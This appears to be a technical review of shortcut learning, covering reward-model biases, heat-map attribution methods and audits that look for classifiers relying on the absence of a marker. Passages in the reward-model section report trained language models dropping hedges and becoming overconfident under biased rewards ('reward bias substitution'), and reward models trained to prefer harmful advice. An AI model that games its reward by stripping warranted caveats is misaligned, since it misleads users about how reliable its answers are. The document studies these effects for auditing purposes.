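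In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label scored best. A well-calibrated model would score the "high" label best mainly on questions where it could identify the right answer. The correlation between preferring "high" and identifying the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for DeBERTa.

Readers also treat a missing hedge as evidence that an answer is reliable. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. The participants relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty, but chose to look up about 90% of the answers with hedges. Removing a hedge from a wrong answer therefore makes people much less likely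 to check it.

### When shorter answers score higher

Earlier reward models often gave longer responses higher scores, which was their best-known bias. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to test whether newer models still do this. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

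| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when padding made it longer. The other four models picked the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. A model with that bias rewards the absence of extra text, so it can score a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

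This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the same reward model with and without curation. The language model that padded the solutions may also have added mistakes or confusing passages, which would justify some of the drop.

The newer models don't give shorter responses higher scores everywhere, either. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27) on the varied responses of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. Puri and Prakash found a similar correlation of 0.34 for the same model on preference pairs. Longer responses may be better in many of these cases. But the results show that a model can reward length in general and still penalise padding in a mathematical solution, so a single correlation between length and score can hide that penalty.

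### Markers on only one side

RewardBench2 contains many cues that could encourage such biases. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of their search for shortcuts to its six subsets. In the subset on staying focused on the question, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected. That is only somewhat higher than the rate for a random response, which is about 75% because the benchmark usually offers one good response and three bad ones.

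The strongest cue in the safety subset was a refusal phrase in response to a prompt asking for personal information. In the held-out data, every such response was the chosen one, and the odds ratio was 161. Refusing is often the right response to such a prompt, so the phrase is partly legitimate evidence. It would become a shortcut if the reward model penalized an equally clear refusal for lacking the usual apology.

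One of the patterns found was a missing full stop. In the subset where several answers are equally good, responses to questions were more likely to be rejected if they did not end with a full stop (odds ratio 1.7). The search could find this pattern because the language model that proposes patterns had phrased it as an absence.

These results are only correlations in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava had no reward model to test here, so they did not check whether removing a refusal phrase or a full stop would lower a score. RewardBench2 is also mainly a test set, so a reward model need not have learned these cues from it. But a model that already relied on them could score higher on the benchmark.

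Puri and Prakash describe an even more one-sided marker in data they did use for training. In their main experiments, they trained reward models to prefer harmful advice. As a control, they also trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite answer was chosen. The chosen answer had an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, and the rejected answer never had one.

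This marker is as one-sided as the coloured patch in the skin archive, but training on pairs has a different effect. In the 59% of pairs where neither answer has an exclamation mark, the marker cancels out and the model learns nothing about it. In the other 41%, only the chosen answer has one. No pair has the mark only in the rejected answer, so the loss can keep falling as the marker's weight grows, and only the other cues and the end of training limit that weight. A sober answer could then score lower for having no exclamation mark.

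Puri and Prakash did not test whether this happened, but they found signs that the control training changed how the model treats hedges, which were 37% more common in the chosen answers. Before training, the difference in hedges between two responses had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in their scores. Afterwards the correlation was 0.26, with more hedged responses tending to score higher. This is the opposite of the bias that Fein and colleagues found, which suggests that the direction depends on the preference data. But the chosen answers were also longer and more polite, so we can't be sure that the hedges caused the change without editing them.

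### What trained language models leave out

A biased reward model does harm mainly if the language model trained on it learns the bias. Some evidence that this happens comes from comparing versions of the same model. Zhou and colleagues found that the original and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. The original and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in a similar way. This fits the idea that training with reward models makes language models drop hedges, but the versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

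In a controlled experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that favoured direct wrong answers in almost 98% of MMLU pairs. Despite that preference, the language model's stated confidence stayed at its original level, and rose only when the researchers also deducted points for length. Responses then became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

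Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as *reward bias substitution*, in which blocking one way to earn reward shifts the pressure to another. A length penalty could also remove hedges simply because they add length. The strongest setting subtracted eight points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so dropping a ten-token hedge would gain 0.8 points even if the hedge had no effect on the reward model's score. The experiment didn't separate these two effects. It measured the model's stated confidence, not how often the model dropped particular phrases.

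The result without a length penalty counts against the claim that training on a reward model biased against hedges always removes them. But the starting model had already been through preference training and may have had few hedges left to remove. Longer training might also have had an effect.

Other reward models lead language models to write more instead. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on the scores of an older reward model, and the average response grew from 274 to 331 words in one and from 301 to 318 in the other. When they edited the reward model to reduce its biases before training, the averages were 285 and 291 words. Hedging was one of the seven attributes their method could edit, but they evaluated the trained models on quality, verbosity and agreement with the user, not on how often the models expressed doubt.

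An increase in length is easy to measure this way, but only someone who knows that a caveat should be there will notice that it is missing. Liu and colleagues used another language model to judge the responses, and such judges often overlook omissions. None of these experiments counted warnings or citations before and after training, so there is little direct evidence that reward models cause language models to drop them. A direct test would train the same language model twice, once with a reward model that penalizes a particular kind of caveat and once with that penalty removed, then count how often each version omits the caveat from responses that need it.

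## Why heat maps miss what is not there

Engineers often look for shortcuts by drawing a heat map over the input. The map colours each part of the input by its *attribution*, a score for how much that part contributed to a chosen output. If the map highlights the coloured patch in a picture of a benign mole, an engineer has reason to suspect a shortcut. But when a classifier wrongly calls a mole without a patch malignant, the patch's absence may have helped to raise the malignancy score, and the map cannot highlight a patch that is not in the picture.

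The problem also occurs with data other than images. Some methods assign no importance to a missing marker even when the marker has its own entry in the data.

### One missing marker, four calculations

Suppose that a simple skin classifier computes its malignancy score as

f = b + wx,

where x is 1 for an image with a patch and 0 for an image without one. Let w be −3, and let 40% of the training images have a patch. A patch-free image then scores three points higher than it would with a patch.

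*Gradient times input* multiplies the slope of the score by the value of the input. For the missing patch here, that is −3 × 0, so its attribution is zero.

*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), each feature's attribution is

(input − baseline) × (average slope of the score between baseline and input).

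The slope in this model is −3 everywhere. For an input without a patch, the usual baseline of zeros gives an attribution of (0 − 0) × −3 = 0. A baseline that has a patch gives (0 − 1) × −3 = +3.

SHAP, a software package for explaining predictions, compares the input with an average over background data. For a linear model with independent features, its documentation gives each feature's attribution as w(x − average x), which here is −3 × (0 − 0.4) = +1.2.

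| Method | Attribution when the patch is missing | Attribution when the patch is present |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline without a patch | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with a patch | +3 | 0 |
| SHAP, average background | +1.2 | −1.8 |

All four calculations are correct, but they compare the image with different things. The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. If neither the input nor the baseline has a patch, the patch contributes nothing to that difference. The evidence from the missing patch is then part of the baseline's score, which the map leaves out. In this model, that evidence is in the learned bias b.

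Gradient times input also depends on how the data is coded. If x were 1 for a missing patch, the method would give the same image an attribution of +3 for an equivalent model. SHAP gives +1.2 under either coding, because 3 × (1 − 0.6) is also 1.2.

The article on baselines gives a medical example of the same problem. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient arrives with a level of zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, the blood sugar gets no attribution. Similarly, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution with a black baseline. The article compares several alternatives, including blurred copies of the image and random noise, but these would not help with a missing patch, because a blurred copy of a patch-free photograph has no patch either and noise does not look like one. Some of the baselines would have to be photographs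 with patches, which could come from a random sample of the training data.

Comparison with an average works well for simple text classifiers. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* explains a film review classifier with a separate input for each word in its vocabulary. A review that never uses "bad" has a value of 0 for that word, and the tutorial notes that missing words are often just as important as those present. The chart can list "bad = 0" because the word has its own input, but a language model that reads the review as a sequence has no input for a word that isn't in it.

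### A missing patch has no location

An image classifier's input has no entry for a missing patch either, only pixels where a patch might have been. Suppose a patch can appear in any of 20 equally likely places and lowers the score by three points wherever it is. Each place then has a patch in 2% of the images. For a patch-free image, SHAP's formula gives each place −3 × (0 − 0.02) = +0.06. The total is still +1.2, but it is spread over all 20 places. If the image has a patch, its place gets −3 × 0.98 = −2.94, which is 49 times as strong. A heat map would therefore show a patch as a bright spot but its absence only as a faint tint. The absence would show clearly only if the marker always appeared in the same place, like a letter in the corner of an X-ray.

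Methods that delete parts of the image have the same difficulty. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) use a network that splits each picture into 196 small squares. They delete one square at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Deleting a square avoids the artefacts of painting over it, but the method can't measure the effect of a missing patch because none of the squares contains it.

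Kang and colleagues' method would also tend to overlook a marker that is present but counts against the correct label. It detects shortcuts by comparing the squares outside the object with those inside it, using either the average influence or the largest. A square outside the object that lowers the model's confidence has a negative influence, so it can't raise either measure.

### A detector that is switched off

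In the linear model, someone who looked at the slope alone, without multiplying it by the input, would at least see that adding a patch lowers the score. Even this clue can disappear in a neural network. Many networks use the *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Let s be the amount of bright colour in part of an image, from 0 to 1, and let a patch detector compute

d = max(0, s − 0.5).

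If the malignancy score is c − 6d, a full patch (s = 1) lowers it by three points, as before. In a patch-free image (s = 0), the detector is off and would stay off if the image were slightly more colourful, so the slope is zero. A method that uses only the slope at that image shows no connection between these pixels and the score, although the score depends on the detector staying off.

Integrated gradients can still detect the connection if its baseline contains a patch. As s goes from 1 to 0, the slope is −6 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is −3 and the attribution is again +3. The method works here because some images along the path activate the detector.

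### Why visualising a unit hides an absence

Researchers can also study a single unit inside the network rather than explain one prediction. *Feature visualisation* usually means finding or generating the input that activates the unit most. If the unit encodes the absence of a concept, its activation falls when that concept appears, so the resulting picture leaves the concept out and shows only whatever else activates the unit.

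Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with their toy network, which sorted images by whether they contained a green pixel. The pictures that most activated the "no green pixel" output showed the red and blue pixels, which are unrelated to the label. A heat map of the same output on an image without green also highlighted only the other colours.

They also tried a *counterfactual* method, which looks for the part of one image that would change the prediction if swapped with part of another. It correctly identified the green pixel. But the swap replaced the green in one image with something else, so the result didn't show whether the network relied on the presence of green, its absence, or both.

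### Looking at the other label's images

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to the standard methods. The first is *non-target attribution*, which computes the attribution for one class's output on inputs that belong to other classes. For the skin classifier, the steps would be:

1. Choose the label whose evidence may include an absence, here "malignant".
2. Take images with other labels, here benign ones, some of which have patches.
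3. Compute the attribution for the malignant score on those images.
4. Look for regions with negative attribution, which lower the malignant score.

In the worked example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave a missing patch an attribution of 0 and a present patch −3. The method and model were the same in both cases, but the effect was visible only in the image with the patch. The sign also matters, because many heat maps show only the size of the attribution, so a patch that counts against "malignant" looks the same as one that counts for it.

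The second change is to visualise a unit by minimisation. Researchers generate an image that lowers the unit's activation as much as possible, or search a collection of photographs for the one that lowers it most. They have to measure the activation before the ReLU, because after the ReLU an input that strongly suppresses the unit and one that merely fails to activate it can both give zero.

Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand to check both changes against a known answer. The network imitates the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how flies see motion. Flies have cells that respond to motion in one direction and respond less when there is also motion in the opposite direction. This helps flies tell ordinary sideways motion from an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once.

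The network receives two consecutive video frames. One channel in its first layer detects rightward motion and another detects leftward motion. The first output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, so it is high only when there is rightward motion and no leftward motion to cancel it. The second output averages the two channels.

On a clip with only rightward motion, ordinary integrated gradients highlighted that motion for the first output, and the most activating picture also showed rightward motion. Neither revealed that leftward motion would have lowered the output. On a clip with motion in both directions, attribution for the same output gave the leftward motion a negative score. The least activating picture also showed leftward motion. For the second output, which encodes no absence, the lowest activation was zero, so minimisation correctly found nothing that suppressed it.

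### Costs and false alarms

Non-target attribution needs more maps. It roughly doubled the computation in a two-label experiment where Hesse and colleagues used attributions during training to correct a biased model. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a full set would require 1,000 maps per photograph instead of one.

Hesse and colleagues suggest using minimisation first to narrow the search. For each channel near the end of a ResNet-50, they found the ten patches that activated it least and computed non-target attributions only for the photographs containing those patches. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for ten random photographs. The selection helped, but even the random photographs had a lot of negative attribution to sort through. The researchers explain this by similar suppressing features in those photographs and noise in the method.

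For this reason they warn that a negative score does not by itself prove an encoded absence. The negative score also rests on an assumption about what would replace the highlighted region. If the replacement lowered the malignant score as much as the original patch did, replacing the patch would not raise that score.

Hesse and colleagues took malignant skin images without patches and measured the negative attribution for a biased model's malignant output. It averaged 927 per image, and 1,469 after they inserted a patch, so almost two thirds of the final amount was present without any patch. The change in the malignant output itself, which fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they inserted the patch, is better evidence. In an insertion test like this, the heat map helps by suggesting what to insert.

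Minimisation can also mislead, because some networks use activation functions that let a unit encode information in strongly negative values. A low activation may then mean that a concept is present, so the least activating picture would show something the unit detects rather than something that suppresses it.

### Pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already looked for missing evidence in *Explanations based on the Missing*, using an idea from medicine called a *pertinent negative*. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. In a classifier, a pertinent negative is a smallest set of features that must stay absent for the prediction to stay the same. For a handwritten 3, it can be a short line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5.

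Their method searches for an addition δ to the image x that minimises

c · max(s₀ − s₁, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖².

Here s₀ is the edited image's score for the original label and s₁ is its highest score for any other label. The first term favours additions that make another label win, up to a margin κ. The next two keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. The last uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to reproduce realistic images, to penalise additions that look unnatural. The constants c, β and γ set the balance between the terms.

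Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives from ordinary negative attributions. A feature with negative attribution is in the image and counts against the label, whereas a pertinent negative is not in the image and its absence supports the label. Pertinent negatives are closer to what one wants to know about a patch-free mole, and finding them doesn't require an image of another class.

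However, the first term depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding the line at the top of the 3 may lower the score for "3", which would make the line's absence evidence for "3". Or it may only raise the score for "5", in which case the model has used only the line's presence. The search accepts the line in both cases. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which would explain why neither method distinguishes the two cases. Comparing the raw scores before and after adding the line would show which one applies.

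A more practical problem is deciding what counts as "nothing" in natural images. In the digit pictures, black means that nothing is there, and adding something means making pixels brighter. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value as "nothing". *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, points out that a background can be any colour, so brightening pixels may erase an object instead of adding one.

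Their solution is to add concepts rather than pixels. For photographs of faces, they trained detectors for 11 attributes, such as makeup and a fringe, and searched for realistic faces in which some attributes increased. The search discouraged decreases but didn't rule them out, and one of the published explanations removed a fringe. For skin lesions, which had no labelled attributes, they used ten learned features related to size, roundness, darkness and the sharpness of the border. One explanation was that the classifier called a lesion a melanoma because it was not rounder. This is easy to understand and fits the fact that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. But none of the ten features stands for a coloured patch, so the method could not have reported that a missing patch mattered unless someone had first thought of patches as a possible attribute.

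### "Not blue" does not mean that blue suppresses the unit

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe units with logical formulas that can include NOT. They described one unit in a scene-recognition network as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To find each formula, they marked the image positions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, then searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched those positions. They measured the match as the area where the two overlap divided by the area covered by either.

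The formula "water AND NOT blue" describes where a unit is highly active, but blue may not suppress the unit. Suppose the unit counts as active above 5, and water adds 4, grey adds 2 and blue adds 0. Grey water reaches 6 and blue water stays at 4, so the formula matches the active positions well even though blue has no effect on the unit.

Hesse and colleagues tested the difference by pasting patches of the negated concepts into photographs that strongly activated each unit. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. The least activating patches had a far larger effect, though they were also more extreme examples. A better search for formulas would not change the meaning of NOT. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) searches for the best possible formula but still scores it by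 overlap.

Such formulas can still suggest what to test. In a network trained on SNLI, Mu and Andreas found a unit that tends to be active when the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis does not, and that adds to the score for "contradiction". The unit's formula includes other words and fits loosely, with an overlap score of 0.123 out of 1, so a test is needed to tell whether the unit encodes the absence of "man". It would if adding "man" to the hypothesis lowered its activation.

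### Bright markers light up anyway

The methods so far fail to highlight missing markers, and even a highlighted marker is less informative than it looks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heat maps show what a model has learned or just what stands out in the picture. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and added a pale, translucent watermark to some. One training set had the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, another had it on half of each, and a third had none.

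Networks trained on the first set learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same bias but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on both test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test photograph, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. They measured the average attribution in the watermark's area relative to the whole image, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. When the watermark was present, its area typically got about twice the image's average, whichever set the network was trained on. Without the watermark, the same area got about the average. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while the choice of biased or balanced training set explained only 2–3%. Attribution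 to the watermark was highest in networks trained without any watermarked photographs.

In the biased set, the presence and absence of the watermark are equally strong evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Clark and colleagues therefore reasoned that if attribution reflected how informative an area is, the watermark's area should score similarly with and without the watermark, at least when its position is fixed. The scores differed, however, and for an image without the watermark, the map looked much the same whether the network had learned to associate a missing watermark with cats or had been trained without any watermarks.

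Two further experiments suggest that the size of the pixel values is partly responsible, as expected from the factor x in gradient times input. In the first, Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that dark pixels had high values, which left the pictures unchanged. Under this coding, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the area *less* attribution with the watermark than without it. So did integrated gradients for networks that had seen watermarks in training. In the second, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in a training set, so that darkness and brightness were equally informative. Four of the five methods still attributed more to lightness in bright images and less in dark ones.

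The study used one kind of small network and the methods' default settings, so its figures may not carry over to larger models. It also doesn't test non-target attribution directly, because Clark and colleagues discarded the signs that method relies on. But it gives a reason to be careful with non-target attribution, since a bright patch may stand out in a map of the malignant score simply because it is bright. Comparing the map with one from a network trained on balanced data would help rule that out.

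The findings also affect how one judges heat maps as a way to catch shortcuts that rely on a marker's presence. A conspicuous marker may draw an engineer's attention whether or not the model uses it, and the engineer may then discover that the model does. An engineer gets no such prompt when the marker is missing.

### Finding inputs that contain the marker

Most of these tools can reveal that a model relies on a marker's absence only if the marker appears somewhere. Non-target attribution needs images that contain it, minimisation needs a collection that contains it or a generator that can produce it, and integrated gradients needs a baseline that includes it. The training data should always supply examples, because a model cannot learn to treat a marker's absence as evidence if no training input had the marker. But an outside auditor may not have those examples. A hospital whose mole photographs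 never include colour patches could draw heat maps for all of them without finding out that the classifier responds to the patches.

People who examine only the classifier's mistakes can miss the shortcut even if they have the right images. The patch lowers the malignant score, and this effect is visible in benign images with patches, which the skin classifier almost always gets right. To see it, an engineer investigating a false alarm on a patch-free mole would have to look at a different patient's correctly classified photograph and draw the heat map for "malignant", the label the classifier rejected.

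## Audits: subgroup tables, edited inputs and reviewers

An auditor who already knows the marker can test for the shortcut without a heat map. The steps are to sort the test inputs by whether they contain the marker, compare the model's errors on the two groups, and then add or erase the marker to see whether the output changes. These checks work equally well for presence-based and absence-based shortcuts, but auditing the two kinds differs when the marker hasn't been identified.

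### The four-cell audit

With two labels, sorting the inputs by label and by whether the marker is present gives four cells. The table shows them for a skin classifier that has learned to associate patches with benign lesions.

| Cell | Error the shortcut encourages | Edit to test |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | None | Erase the patch |
| Benign, no patch | False alarm | Paste a patch |
| Malignant, with a patch | Missed cancer | Erase the patch |
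| Malignant, no patch | None | Paste a patch |

An auditor who recorded "patch missing" instead of "patch present" would get the same four groups of images and the same four error rates. The edits would also be the same and only their names would swap, so pasting in a patch would be called removing "patch missing".

The audit should report every cell, because the shortcut improves accuracy in two of them and an overall average can hide the harm in the other two. The four cells also help distinguish a shortcut from a difference in difficulty. A classifier that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer gives higher malignancy scores to patch-free images, both benign and malignant. If patch-free images are merely harder to classify, the benign ones should score higher than their patched counterparts and the malignant ones lower.

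Images with and without a marker may differ in other ways too, so the audit also needs insertion and removal tests. Each test needs a control edit of the same kind and size that leaves the marker as it was, such as pasting a skin-coloured square or erasing a piece of ordinary skin. Let s be the raw score for B, the label that goes with the missing marker. Then

insertion effect = s(marker added) − s(control added)

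removal effect = s(marker erased) − s(control area erased),

each averaged over many inputs. An absence-based shortcut for B should make the insertion effect negative and the removal effect positive. With two labels, separating the effect of the marker's absence from that of its presence also takes a neutral model for comparison, such as the detector that Zhang and colleagues retrained on speech without silence.

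### When a cell is empty

The skin archive has no malignant images with a patch. An auditor can still compare benign images with and without one, which shows false alarms but not missed cancers. The check for difficulty can't be run, because it needs malignant images both with and without a patch. A table of "worst group" accuracy would leave out malignant images with a patch, the group where the classifier is most likely to fail.

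An empty cell in a subgroup table doesn't mean that such cases never occur. None of the 2,506 malignant images contains a patch, but the true share of malignant images with patches could still be as high as about 0.12% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), and it could be much higher at another hospital.

If every benign training image has a patch and no malignant one does, as in the synthetic archive that Hesse and colleagues built, two cells of the subgroup table are empty. Marker and label then coincide exactly, so comparing unedited images from that source can't separate them. The auditor has to edit images or collect new ones. Pasting patches onto malignant images fills one cell, and erasing them from benign images fills the other. If the test set contains no patches, the auditor can't run a removal test but can still run an insertion test if they know what a patch looks like.

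Accuracy figures are unreliable for cells with few examples. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested models on MultiNLI, the hardest of their six cells, neutral pairs with a negation word, held only 87 pairs. BERT was right on 62% of them, but the sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way.

### How UNMASK searches for markers

Most audits start without a known marker. UNMASK, the search method that Ravuru and Srivastava developed for text classifiers, turns a language model's guesses into rules and then tests them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, in five steps:

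1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the software merges near-duplicates. This reduced 625 proposals to 172 rules.
3. A statistical filter keeps rules with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 for some label, meaning that the label's odds are that many times higher when the rule is true. The result must hold again in data set aside for this purpose. The software then ranks the remaining rules and keeps ten.
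4. A screening test looks at inputs for which the rule is true but its label is wrong. A rule passes if the classifier predicts that label more often there than it does when the rule is false.
5. GPT-4o rewrites inputs so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The classifier counts as using the rule if the label's probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

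BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six. The table shows six of the ten rules. "Coverage" is the share of the label's examples for which the rule is true.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Fall in probability (BERT) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | 11.1 points | Both |
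| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | 7.9 points | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 6.4% | 8.6 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | 7.4 points | Neither |

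The last rule had the highest odds ratio but failed the final test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut. But the test used only 27 examples, and BERT's probability fell more than it did for some rules that passed, so the result is weak evidence either way.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted rewrites from two tasks and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the pattern. However, the final test compares each rewrite only with its original, with no control rewrite that keeps the pattern. When an input contained several patterns, GPT-4o also tried to remove them together, so the fall in probability can overstate the effect of any one rule. Still, when the same procedure tested 13 rules about words such as "excellent" and "terrible" in film reviews, the average changes were below one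 percentage point, so rewriting a text does not automatically produce a large effect.

### Where the search favours presence

Steps 3 to 5 each check only whether the pattern's presence supports a label. In the imaginary dataset from the discussion of three labels, 95% of A and C have a marker but only 5% of B do, so the marker's absence has an odds ratio of 361 for B. The filter checks only the marker's presence, which makes B less likely, so it discards the pair.

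The marker's presence has an odds ratio of 19 for both A and C, which is high enough to pass. But the filter also rejects any rule that holds for more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that the rule is part of the label's meaning. The marker appears in 95% of A examples and 95% of C examples, so the search would drop these pairs too and miss the shortcut.

A rule written as "does not contain the marker" would reverse the direction of all three steps. The instructions to GPT-4o allow such rules, because they define word patterns by the "presence, absence, or frequency" of words. One of the verified rules already includes an absence. It is true when only one of the two sentences contains "never" or a similar word, so it covers hypotheses that lack a negative word found in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that models might learn such a rule for contradiction. The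 test combines this case with the one where only the hypothesis contains the negative word, so it doesn't show whether BERT and RoBERTa used the absence.

The 90% limit also excludes some negated rules. If fewer than 10% of a label's examples contain a marker, the rule "does not contain the marker" is true of more than 90% of them, so the filter rejects it. It would reject "does not contain a patch" as a rule for malignant images in the skin archive, because none of those images contains a patch. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the limit as optional, and an auditor looking for absence-based shortcuts would have to raise it or switch it off.

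Some negated rules could pass even with the limit. If the two labels have equal shares, the published figures imply that about 14% of the sample's entailed and neutral hypotheses contain a negation word. The rule "no negation word" would then cover 86% of entailments, with an odds ratio of about 1.8. Its score would be about 0.44, higher than the 0.355 of the lowest rule selected. The rule isn't among the ten selected, so either GPT-4o never proposed it or the software merged it with another rule.

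The simplest fix is to test every rule together with its negation, which only requires putting "not" in front of the code. Running the rules as code is also more reliable than asking a language model whether a pattern is present. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B, its answers matched the code 99.5% of the time for simple patterns but 84.8% for patterns with two conditions or a negation. A smaller Gemini model's answers matched 58.2% of the time for the latter.

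For a negated rule, the final step would have to add a marker instead of removing one. This is harder in text, where an added "not" usually changes the answer. But if the premise is about a man running in a park, the hypothesis "A man is outdoors" can become "A man is not indoors" and still be entailed.

### Concept scores with and without a sign

Image models need a different approach, because code can't search an image for a patch the way it searches text for a word. Auditors often test whether a concept is *decodable*, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the activity in one of the model's layers. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that this test is misleading, because a concept can be decodable merely by correlating with the diagnosis in the audit images.

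The ICON method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activity each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It first finds a few independent combinations of the concepts that are reflected in the layer. It then divides the variation in each combination among the original concepts and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains. A large unexplained share can mean that the auditor has left a shortcut off the list of concepts.

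Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin photographs by adding an artificial microscope lens to some of the melanoma images. They trained ten networks, with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. The lens's share of the total importance given to the listed concepts and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43% at the network's output.

They then audited the network that had never seen the lens, using image sets in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time, whereas a standard decoding method gave it up to 12%.

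ICON's scores for a marker should be the same whether its presence or its absence is recorded, though the experiments did not test this. If a marker adds w to an image's score and appears in a share p of the images, it contributes a variance of w²p(1 − p). Recording its absence instead changes w to −w and p to 1 − p, which leaves the variance the same. The variance is zero if all or none of the audit images have the marker, so ICON needs images with and without it.

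A share of variance has no sign, so 43% doesn't show whether the lens raises or lowers the melanoma score. The experiment put the lens only on melanoma images. To create an absence-based shortcut for melanoma, one would instead add the lens to most images of the other diagnoses and to few or no melanomas. ICON should then show that the lens matters, but the auditor would still need an insertion test to learn that its absence raises the melanoma score.

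A method with signed scores can show directly whether a concept raises or lowers the probability of an answer. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited models that answer questions about images in words. For each concept, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how strongly the concept appears in a set of images. They then measured whether a small step in that direction raised or lowered the probability of the answer "malignant". Their statistical test was two-sided, so it kept concepts that lower the probability, which UNMASK would exclude.

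The method can test tens of thousands of concepts, including the 20,000 most common English words. For OpenFlamingo-4B, an open model, the concepts that lowered the probability of "malignant" included "neck" and "hair". Janizek and colleagues checked this with generated pictures, and the model gave "malignant" a lower probability for lesions on a face, neck or scalp than for lesions on plain skin. A negative score for "coloured patch" would likewise mean that adding a patch lowers the malignancy score, so a missing patch leaves it higher.

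In a test with artificial shapes, Janizek and colleagues gave a feature opposite correlations with the label in the training images and the audit images. Their method found the true direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations between images and outputs. Their method didn't work for features such as "left" and "top", so it might not detect a model that relies on where a marker appears. It also measures the effect of a small step, so it could miss a patch detector that is inactive in most images.

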